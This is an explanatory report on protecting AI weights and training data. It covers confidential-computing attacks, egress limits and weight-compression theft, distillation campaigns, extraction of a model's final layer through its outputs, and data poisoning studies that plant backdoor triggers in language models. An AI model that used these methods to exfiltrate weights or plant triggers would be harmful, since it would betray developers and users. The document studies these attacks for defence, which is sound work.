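| GPU | Model (billions of weights) | Workload | Requests at once | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral (7) | 10 new requests per second | Varies | 15% |
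| One H100 | Qwen3 (30) | 5 new requests per second | Varies | 17% |
| One B200 | Qwen3 (8) | Standard software | 16 / 64 | 34% / 39% |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5 (72) | Software patched for confidential mode | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
| One B200 | Nemotron (120) | Software settings that avoid overlapping transfers | 16 / 64 | 2.8% / 1.7% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax (229) | Long answers, patched software | 8 / 128 | None / 5.4% |
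| Eight B200s | MiniMax (229) | Short answers, patched software | 32 | 14% |
| Eight B200s | In-house models (41 and 43) | Training | Not applicable | 10–13% |
| One B300 | Qwen3.6 (27) | Standard software / one setting changed | 128 | 21% / 9% |

Wang and colleagues give larger losses for the H100, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they calculate them as percentages of the slower speed. The figures above are percentages of normal speed, to match the other rows. Wang and colleagues also found that users waited 22% longer for the first token from the smaller model and 28% longer from the larger one.

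The losses show no clear trend with model size. The worst result in the table is for one of the smallest models, and patched software nearly eliminated the loss on a model nine times larger. The tests differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of size, but software settings plainly matter more. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Both companies have a commercial interest in this technology, but both teams also published the poor results from standard software.

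Loading a model can also be much slower in confidential mode. A B300 in this mode took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B with the usual software. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening several encrypted channels in advance and using them in parallel. So for most services, speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid confidential computing, provided that someone tunes the software.

### Attacks through the memory slot

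In 2025, researchers published three attacks on this protection that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. The attacks exploit a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. Unlike AES-GCM, which uses a new nonce for every message, the processors' encryption adds nothing new to each write, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. Someone watching the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

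WireTap used this to extract the key that signs attestation reports for SGX, Intel's older system for protecting a single program. The attack required physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Battering RAM instead makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, which gives the attacker a way into protected memory. It works against Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, says the device costs less than 50 euros.

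WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the approach to the newer DDR5, on recent Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs control of the operating system as well as access to the memory slot, and the attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign false reports for any computer. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different machine as their own and ran unprotected AI software that passed every check. If a developer sent weights abroad, a thief could use a false report to obtain the data key and decrypt the whole model on an ordinary computer.

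Neither Intel nor AMD treats these physical attacks as flaws it has to fix. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption was not designed to stop attackers with physical access to the memory, though an optional integrity mode on newer processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announced no plans for a fix. AMD has sometimes offered updates for attacks it considers out of scope, as it did for another physical attack in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

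Chuang and colleagues say that a software update cannot change how current Intel processors encrypt memory. Intel's SGX for personal computers did vary the encryption with each write, but it protected far less memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that Intel discontinued that version partly because it hurt performance, and calls it unrealistic to wait for better hardware.

### Attacks from the host's software

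Several attacks published in 2026 require only control of the hypervisor or other host software, not physical access to the server. Confidential computing is supposed to protect against attackers with this control.

In *TDXRay* (2026), Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues recovered users' prompts from a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. Before a model processes a prompt, software breaks the text into tokens by looking up each word or part of a word in a table. The host cannot read the table in the protected memory, but it can detect which parts of it the virtual machine looks at. Because each token is stored in a known place, the host can reconstruct the text. The reconstructions were more than 90% similar to the original prompts, according to *OTRO* (2026), a paper on defending against the attack.

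Encrypting the link to the GPU does not help, because the leak happens on the main processor before the GPU receives anything. Trail of Bits had listed the same kind of leak as only an informational finding in its review of WhatsApp a year earlier. Hornetz and colleagues reported the leak to Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2025. Intel's rules exclude this type of side channel, and AMD's *TDXRay* said the same of similar leaks on AMD's chips.

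Service operators can fix this leak themselves by using a lookup method that accesses memory in the same pattern whatever the user types. Hornetz and colleagues built one for Llama 3.2's full vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and it added little delay compared with the time the model takes to answer. To stop side channels, Apple uses confidential computing and also verifies the software that Google runs outside the virtual machine, which should make it harder for the host to install a spying tool.

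AMD's system has had more direct failures. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) found that a malicious hypervisor could make AMD's security processor work from outdated memory, and use this to read and change everything in a virtual machine that had passed attestation. The attack worked every time on the two recent processors tested. AMD accepted that its system is meant to protect against this and issued an advisory. Fabricked, a related attack described by Tom's Hardware, uses startup firmware under the host's control to read protected memory and forge attestation reports.

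Patches can close such holes, and an owner can refuse to release keys to a machine that lacks them. This refusal doesn't protect the owner if an attacker already has the secret from which a chip derives its signing keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts this secret from AMD's older Milan processors. Because the secret is built into the chip, an attacker who has it could sign reports showing up-to-date firmware on an unpatched machine.

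### When the host is the suspect

Confidential computing still makes theft harder for another customer on the same server, an administrator with no access to the server room, or an intruder who has broken in over the network. They would need an unpatched flaw or help from someone inside the building.

A dishonest host owns the servers, controls the operating system and can open the machines in private. The cost of an interposer would hardly deter it, let alone the state agencies that SL4 on RAND's scale is meant to stop. A government may also be able to order a host to cooperate.

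Most proposed remedies check where a machine is and who controls it. Intel suggests that data centres use certificates to prove which machines are theirs. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking a machine's location or releasing keys only to chips on an approved list, while *TEE Anchor* would have a trusted organisation vouch for particular machines. These measures stop a stranger with a stolen attestation key from posing as a respectable data centre, but they don't protect against the data centre itself, because its machines are approved.

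The danger is greater for weights than for prompts, because a host needs to break into only one machine once to get a permanent copy of a model. One compromised machine exposes only the prompts that reach it. Google and Meta also send requests through outside relays that hide users' identities, so an attacker cannot easily direct a particular person's prompts to that machine. A host that compromised all its servers could still read every prompt, but it would have to tamper with far more hardware without anyone noticing.

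A developer should therefore send weights only to a host it would trust with physical custody of them, and use confidential computing to protect them from the host's mistakes, its other customers and individual employees. If the developer does not trust any host in a country, it can keep the weights in its home country and let customers abroad send prompts over the network.

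## Stopping weights and data from leaving a network

A developer that keeps its weights on its own network still has to connect the machines holding them to the outside world so that customers can receive the model's outputs. An intruder who takes over one of those machines can try to send the weights out through the same connection. The developer can inspect what leaves its network, or limit how much leaves. Inspection suits small, recognisable data such as customer records, while a limit suits weights because they are large.

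### Inspecting outgoing data

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software checks outgoing data and applies the company's rules to it. It runs on staff laptops, mail servers and the gateway between the company and the internet. Since TLS encrypts most web traffic, the gateway has to decrypt each connection, inspect it and encrypt it again. This works only for computers the company has set up to trust the gateway's certificate.

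The simplest rules use labels. An employee marks a spreadsheet "confidential", and the software blocks anyone from sending a file with that mark to an outside address. If someone copies the cells into a new file, the new file won't have the label, so the rule won't block it.

Pattern rules check the content itself. A payment card number usually has 16 digits, and the last is a checksum of the others. One in ten random 16-digit numbers passes the checksum, so a sensible rule also checks for a nearby word such as "expiry", or for many card numbers in one message.

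Exact-match fingerprints produce fewer false alarms. A hospital can hash each patient's name, date of birth and record number together and give the hashes to the gateway, which hashes the same combinations in outgoing messages. A match means the message contains a real patient's details. The hashes need a secret key, because otherwise a thief with a stolen list of names and birthdays could find the record numbers by trying all one billion nine-digit possibilities. For documents, the software hashes short overlapping passages, so a copied paragraph still matches inside a new file.

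When a rule matches, the software can record the event, warn the sender, ask a manager to approve the transfer, or block it. Many companies only warn when someone sends a single record, since doctors and sales staff have to do that every day, but block a transfer of a thousand records.

All these methods would catch a labelled spreadsheet of patient records in an ordinary email, but none would recognise its contents if the sender had first encrypted it with a password. Re-encoding the file can also hide its contents. Base64, a common way of writing files as plain text, turns "patient" into "cGF0aWVudA==". Good DLP software decodes Base64 and opens ordinary ZIP files, but it cannot decode a code the thief has invented.

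If an AI developer blocks every file its software cannot read, it will also block the encrypted model shards it sends as part of its normal business. An encrypted shard looks like random bytes whether it is going to a customer or a thief. Fingerprinting the unencrypted shards does not help much, because slightly rounding the weights changes every hash but barely affects the model.

### Limiting the volume

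Model weights are much larger than most secrets and the answers a model gives. A 1,000-word answer takes about six kilobytes, so a one-terabyte model is as large as about 167 million such answers. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave the network in a given time, can therefore slow the removal of weights while still letting answers through. It also works on encrypted and re-encoded files, because it depends only on the amount of data.

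The shortest possible time for a theft over the network is:

minimum time = size ÷ permitted rate

One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so sending it at one megabit per second (10⁶ bits per second) takes 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days. A thief who first compresses the model fourfold needs about 23 days.

The limit on outgoing data has to cover the combined traffic of every machine with a copy of the weights. If 1,000 servers can each send one megabit per second, a thief who controls them all can take a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. The limit should therefore be set at the boundary of the whole site. If two sites hold the same model, a thief can take half from each.

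A slow theft can still succeed if nobody notices it, so the developer also needs people watching for unusual traffic. It should also set its limit on outgoing data using the model's compressed size, not its full size. Companies already compress models up to fourfold to run them more cheaply. A thief can compress them further, because the stolen copy does not have to work straight away. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a shared table, then repairs the damage with a little extra training.

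Researchers shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After further training to recover lost accuracy, on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used, its score on a multiple-choice exam fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 1.15 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model would take 13 days to send out of a network at one megabit per second.

The result was much worse for a larger model, with seven billion weights. At about 1.5 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although the repair used only a twentieth as much text. Brown and colleagues suspect that very large models compress best, perhaps to 0.1 bits per weight. Their evidence is a 70-billion-weight model whose compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but they did not test whether the compressed model still worked.

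They also tried changing the weights to make theft harder. Training a model to be less compressible helped by only 3–10%. Another defence repeatedly alters the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. In part of the model, for instance, only the product of two weight matrices matters, so the developer can multiply one by a matrix and the other by its inverse. A thief can undo much of this by converting every piece to a standard form. Brown and colleagues got one converted layer working quickly, but relearning a whole model was much harder.

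Their most practical defence was a watermark recording where and when a copy was made. It cannot prevent theft, but it can show which data centre a stolen copy came from. Adding the watermark to one layer took a tenth of a second. It survived further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

### Serving customers under a limit

A cap of one megabit per second allows about 1.8 billion words of plain text a day. That would be plenty for a research group, but OpenAI was already generating around 100 billion words a day in 2024, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman (cited in Greenblatt, 2024, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*). Sending that many words takes an average of 56 megabits per second, enough to transfer a terabyte in 40 hours.

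An intruder could not easily take over all that traffic, because customers would notice if their answers stopped arriving. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief controls up to 200,000 of a service's 100 million daily accounts and can use up to a tenth of the data those accounts receive. The table shows the results of their formula at those upper limits for a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights.

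| What each account receives per day | Time to take the full model | Time if compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The right-hand column is pessimistic, since slightly milder compression lowered even the 1.5-billion-weight model's exam score by eight points. The calculation also does not account for the chance that the thief's 200,000 accounts would attract attention. But the differences between the rows do not depend on those assumptions. A developer can avoid most of the problem by generating images, voice and video on separate servers, so that only text has to leave the machines that hold the language model's weights.

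The text can also be compressed. Greenblatt proposes running a weaker model, one whose theft would matter less, on both sides of the boundary. Whenever the weaker model correctly predicts the stronger model's next token, almost no data has to cross. In an early experiment with small models, this method used less than one bit per token, compared with about 17 bits to pick a token from a vocabulary of 100,000.

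Greenblatt hoped to reach 0.1 bits per token, though the experiment suggested that this would need further improvements. At that rate, a model could write a short book for everyone on Earth and send out ten terabytes, a tenth of the 100 terabytes of weights he imagined for a future model. He gave the scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance of being useful at all. He later became less optimistic because developers had started making smaller models. Developers can, however, save some bandwidth by not sending users the model's reasoning.

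Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, compressed text further by letting the wording change. They asked a model to rewrite its answer briefly, then compressed the rewrite to about 3% of the original answer's size. On coding and maths tests, choosing more compressible answers did not reduce accuracy. At 3%, sending OpenAI's 100 billion words a day would take under two megabits per second.

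Another experiment used a version of Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku, a small model, drafted an answer and asked ten yes-or-no questions about it, and Claude Opus, a much stronger model, answered each with one bit. Of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve, Haiku then corrected between 7% and 72%, depending on the test. But Haiku often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. On school maths problems it corrected 19% alone and 23% with Opus, and on a harder maths competition it did slightly better alone. Much of the gain therefore came from letting Haiku reason for longer, so rewriting looks like a more dependable way to save bandwidth.

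A limit on outgoing data does not reveal whether stolen data is hidden in the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) therefore proposes checking whether the model would really have produced those answers.

### Limits in practice

Anthropic introduced egress limits, which cap the rate at which data can leave its network, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits preliminary and more experimental than its other security measures, and gives no figure for the permitted rate. To set the limits, staff had to work out what was leaving the network and why, which also helped them detect unusual traffic. Anthropic hopes to lower the rates until even a thief who controlled much of the system would struggle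 to copy the weights out before someone noticed. It may eventually move the weights to a network with no outside connection.

Anthropic also requires a second person to approve an employee's access to weights, so an intruder who steals one employee's account cannot get the weights with that account alone. The employee must log in with a physical security key and explain the request, and the access expires after a limited time.

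Anthropic does not claim that its ASL-3 standard stops "sophisticated insiders", its term for people who have or can request access to systems that process weights. These employees are the best placed to steal a model. Two-person approval makes theft harder, but an insider could fool a colleague with a plausible request, or the colleague could agree to help.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter design to stop attacks by the most capable states. Every machine that needs direct access to the weights goes inside an enclosure in a single building. Hardware at the boundary limits how much data can leave, so an intruder cannot raise the limit by taking over a server. The machines run only software that the company has tested and signed, and engineers cannot write and run code inside the enclosure.

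Anything too large for the cap has to leave on encrypted drives. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. To save bandwidth, the machines can remove the model's reasoning and combine results before sending them out. Under the draft, each company chooses its own rate, but a company whose weights are not much larger than its outputs needs other protections.

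This design would make it very hard to train one model across several sites. An update of two bytes for each of a trillion weights would take 185 days to send at one megabit per second. The draft suggests sending updates by courier once a day, but describes this as speculative.

The SL5 network also has no machines that the public can reach. The design is mainly for a laboratory using its own models to do AI research, so it does not have to support a busy public service. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models for customers at SL5.

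### Insiders and trusted recipients

Egress limits at the developers' own data centres would probably not have prevented either of the model leaks that RAND cited. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and someone posted a copy online. Mistral's chief executive blamed its January 2024 leak on an employee of a customer with early access. A developer that sends its weights to someone else depends on the recipient's security. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including approval by more than one person.

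Staff can also take secrets much smaller than a model. Thiergart mentioned a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. According to US prosecutors, the engineer, Linwei Ding, copied material from confidential files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Checks that rely on file labels or hashes of whole files would miss text copied into a new file, though software that fingerprints passages might have recognised it.

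In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model before leaving for OpenAI. xAI said he had renamed and compressed files before uploading them. Those changes would make the files harder for inspection software to recognise.

A volume limit would hardly slow this kind of theft. At one megabit per second, 500 one-megabyte documents would take 67 minutes to leave the network, as would the hospital's 100,000 patient letters. To protect secrets stored in such small amounts of data, a company has to rely on restricting who can open them, recording who does, and noticing when someone copies far more than their job requires.

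### Staff who paste secrets into chatbots

Most employees who put confidential material into a chatbot are just trying to get their work done. Samsung restricted such tools in 2023 after engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT. In January 2026 Politico reported that the acting head of CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The uploads set off automatic security warnings.

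Cyberhaven, which sells data loss prevention (DLP) software, reported in 2025 that about 35% of the data employees put into AI tools was sensitive, up from 11% two years earlier. Cyberhaven benefits from alarming figures, and its customers may not be typical companies. The rise is still plausible, since employees now use chatbots for a much wider range of work.

Under a limit of one megabit per second, a 100,000-word document can still leave the network in about five seconds, so a company has to inspect the text rather than rely on the limit. Data loss prevention (DLP) software in the browser can do this before TLS encrypts the prompt. It can recognise a customer's record number or a passage from a known contract, but it may miss an employee's own summary of a secret merger.

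Blocking chatbots altogether encourages staff to use them on their phones, where the employer cannot see what they send. It is usually better to give staff an approved service with suitable contract terms and block only the most sensitive material, though the employer still has to trust that service with everything else.

### Copying a model through its answers

Someone without access to a model's weights can still learn about them from its outputs. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that the outputs of some commercial services revealed one layer of the model's weights exactly.

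In its last step, a language model turns a list of d internal numbers, h, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying h by a matrix of weights, W:

z = Wh

The list of scores, z, may have 100,000 entries, while d is only a few thousand. Every list is a combination of the same d columns of W, so once an attacker has collected d sufficiently different lists, any further list is a combination of those. The attacker can find d by noting when this happens, and can recover W from the lists, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

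The services showed only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but they also let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. Together, these features let users reconstruct the complete list of scores. Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models this way for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack did not recover any deeper layers. In a trillion-weight model with a hidden dimension (d) of 10,000, the final layer would hold about a billion weights, or 0.1% of the total.

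Distillation copies a model's abilities, but not its weights, by training another model on its answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. An egress limit does not stop outsiders from doing the same, because every answer they collect is output the service meant to send.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use.

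The companies bought access through resellers that spread requests across many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

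Later campaigns were much larger. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, according to *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic attributed 151 million of these, made between May and July, to Alibaba, or roughly 1.6 million a day. Many of the prompts were designed to make Claude reveal its full reasoning, which Anthropic normally shows only in summary. Reasoning is especially useful for training another model.

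### How much copying explains

In their joint warning of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI strategy and said it had significantly shortened development times and cut costs. Anthropic has argued that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that people are therefore wrong to take it as evidence that US export controls have failed.

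The published counts do not establish this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector. Anthropic also has an interest in the argument, since it competes with these companies and supports the export controls. Fortune (2026) also asked where standard industry practice begins, given how widely developers use distillation.

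If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges reported in February would give 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token training set. Alibaba's 151 million would give about 1%. Neither could replace the ordinary text from which a model learns language and general knowledge. But the later stages of training, which teach a model to write code or use tools, need far less data, and good examples are expensive to produce, so copied answers could save a lot of work there.

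DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would provide only 150 million tokens, which seems too little to explain much of its progress. However, Anthropic could count only the exchanges with Claude that it detected, and the US agencies say DeepSeek has been distilling American models since at least 2024. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled in earlier research usually performed much worse than the originals. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, but only the accused companies have everything needed to do this.

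### The cost to honest users

Service operators can make distillation harder by limiting how many requests an account can send, checking customers' identities and looking for groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because copiers most often exploited those routes. The tighter checks also apply to honest students and small companies.

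Automatic detection can also flag many innocent people. Suppose a service has ten million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones used for copying. A detector that catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will flag 22,800 fraudulent accounts and 100,000 honest ones. More than four in five flagged accounts would be honest, so banning them all automatically would be a mistake. Looking for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card, should reduce the errors, but colleagues at one company may also share a card.

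Hiding information also makes a model harder to study and check. When a service withholds token probabilities, researchers lose a useful way to measure how certain the model is. When it shows only a summary of the reasoning, users find it harder to spot where an answer went wrong. Anthropic is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. That will be difficult, because a clear, correct and well-explained answer is useful both to customers and as training data.

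## Moving training data, or training without moving it

A European hospital that wants a company in Virginia to fine-tune a model on its patient letters has three options. It can send the letters, send an altered version that reveals less about the patients, or keep the letters and have the model trained in its own building.

### A controlled transfer

The hospital first lists what information the letters contain, how sensitive each kind of information is and who is responsible for it. It then removes whatever the company does not need, so that those details cannot be stolen in transit or from the company. For example, a model that summarises discharge letters does not need phone numbers or insurance numbers.

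The main official advice on the remaining steps is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It has no direct replacement. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and agencies from seven other countries revised a broader guide to AI suppliers in March, but the New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, still refers readers to the 2025 document for data security.

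The NSA and its partners recommend a provenance record, which is a signed, add-only ledger that shows where each item came from and every later change. If a doctor corrects a letter, she signs the new version and the ledger keeps the old entry. A company that finds bad records from one clinic can then trace which training runs used them.

The hospital also hashes the files and signs the list of hashes, as a developer does with weights. The company checks the files against that list again before each training run. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

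A contract should specify which staff may open the letters and from which countries, how long the company may keep them, and whether it may train other models on them or pass them to contractors. A contract cannot authorise a transfer that the law forbids, such as certain bulk sales of Americans' health data to China.

When the letters arrive, the company should keep them on an isolated system and scan them for malicious content before moving them to its main network, as NCSC-NZ advises. At the end of the contract, it deletes them and signs a deletion certificate listing each copy, the method, the date and the person responsible. The hospital can rely on the certificate in court, but the certificate cannot prove that no copy survives. Deleting the letters also does not remove anything the model has memorised from them.

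### Poisoned data

As with weights, hashes cannot reveal bad examples that someone planted before the hospital signed the files. Such examples can teach a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to make a language model respond to a hidden trigger. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 of these documents in the training data, but with 250, every model, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, wrote gibberish when given the trigger.

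The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is fairly harmless, and the biggest models today are much larger than the 13 billion weights of the largest one tested. But an attacker can plausibly get 250 documents into a collection of billions.

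The NSA and its partners describe a cheap way to poison public training data. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the pictures stay on the original sites. When one of those domains expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the pictures. Buying enough domains to poison a dataset costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Users can detect the replacements by checking the pictures against their hashes, if whoever compiled the list recorded them at the start.

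The other method targets Wikipedia, and hashes do not help against it. The site publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied and leave volunteers no time to undo the change. An attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia could counter this by copying pages in a random order or holding back recent edits until someone has reviewed them.

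The agencies also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data, so that the model "forgets" the poison. Newer evidence shows this can backfire. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

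Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone don't link German to the name rather than to the number task, because every example contains both. Adding clean lists, which have the same task without the name, points to the name as the cause. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect. A company that tests a new dataset in isolation could therefore find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing it with similar data. The company should also test the model trained on the final mixture.

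Automatic filters for poisoned training data give uneven results. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned pictures that caught at least 90% of the poisoned examples in each of 19 datasets, while three earlier filters averaged between 7% and 47%. In the worst case, the new filter also threw out 16% of the clean examples. Poisoned text can be harder to detect. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most of the filters tested found none of 100 poisoned examples among about 5,000 harmless ones, because the poisoned ones looked like normal maths exercises.

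Testers can also search a finished model for triggers by trying many words and watching for odd behaviour. In *ToxScreen* (2026), the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. Since a careful attacker can get past all these checks, a developer should limit who can add training data and keep a record of who added what.

### Making records safer to send

The hospital can also alter the letters to hide whom they describe. Here is how one invented patient's details might look in each form.

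| Form | What the company receives |
|---|---|
| Original | Maria Keller, born 14 March 1961, postcode 69003, diabetes, admitted 2 May 2025 |
| Pseudonymised | Patient 40817, born 14 March 1961, postcode 69003, diabetes, admitted 2 May 2025 |
| Anonymised | Woman in her sixties, south-east France, diabetes, admitted in 2025 |
| Synthetic | A made-up woman of 58 with diabetes, admitted in June 2025 |

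Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes, and the hospital keeps the list that links them. This preserves nearly everything useful, and the hospital can still find the right patient if the company reports an error. But the remaining details often identify people. In 2016 Australia's health department published billing records for about 2.9 million people with encrypted patient numbers. Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague showed in *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) that they could identify patients without breaking the encryption, by matching years of birth and medical procedures with facts already known about them.

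Anonymisation removes or blurs details until nobody can reasonably work out who a record describes. One common test requires every combination of traits in the data to fit at least, say, ten people. This gets harder as the number of traits grows. Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye estimated in 2019 that 15 demographic traits would be enough to identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. The estimate comes from a statistical model, and an attacker would have to know all 15 traits.

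Letters are harder to anonymise than tables because any sentence can identify the patient. For example, a note that a patient fell while opening the town's new bridge may reveal that the patient is the mayor. Language models also make it easier to exploit small clues. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues had language models guess traits such as location and income from Reddit posts, and the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

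Synthetic data come from a model that learns the patterns in real records and then generates new records. The patients in these records are not real, but a generator can copy unusual details from someone who is. Theresa Stadler, Bristena Oprisanu and Carmela Troncoso tested several generators in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022) and found that an attacker could often tell from the synthetic records whether an unusual person had been in the original data. If everyone in the original data has HIV, this reveals the person's diagnosis. Generators that protected these people better also produced less useful data, and it was hard to predict which patients would remain exposed.

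The hospital should therefore handle pseudonymised letters as carefully as the originals, and have someone try to re-identify patients from any altered version before calling it anonymous.

### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a model without moving the records. A central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own letters and returns either the new weights or the change in them, called an update. The server averages the results and sends out the improved model for another round.

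The usual method, from a 2017 paper by Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google, gives hospitals with more data more influence:

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights from hospital k, nₖ is the number of letters at that hospital, and n is the total number of letters. Suppose three hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 letters, and after training, one of the weights is 0.2 at the first, 0.4 at the second and 0.5 at the third. The server sets that weight to (0.1 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.44.

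For a trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight, each hospital would have to send two terabytes per round. Hospitals can avoid this by training a small set of extra weights, often about 1% of the model's size or less, and leaving the rest unchanged. Each hospital still needs a copy of the full model, so the developer has to trust every hospital with its weights. Federated learning therefore suits open models and small specialist ones better than a company's most valuable model.

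*Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Ittai Dayan and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the largest medical trials of the method, which trained a model called EXAM on 16,148 cases at 20 institutions around the world. EXAM used emergency patients' chest X-rays, vital signs and blood tests to predict how much oxygen they would need. On a standard accuracy measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it averaged above 0.92, which was 16% better than models each institution had trained on its own patients.

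Nobody pooled the EXAM records, so the trial could not show how much accuracy was lost by keeping them apart. Micah Sheller and colleagues made that comparison in 2020 with brain tumour scans from ten institutions. They had all the scans in one place and simulated a federation by splitting them up again. Federated training reached 99% of the quality of ordinary training on the pooled scans. A real federation could do worse, because hospitals use different equipment and record data differently, and nobody can check all the data for mistakes.

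### Secure aggregation

Even if the letters stay at the hospital, the updates it sends to the server can reveal some of their contents. A language model has a table with one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. In many models, training on a letter changes only the rows for tokens in that letter, so the server can list the letter's words by checking which rows changed. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han recovered whole images and pieces of text by adjusting random data until it produced the same update as the real data. Recovering the data is harder when an update combines many letters.

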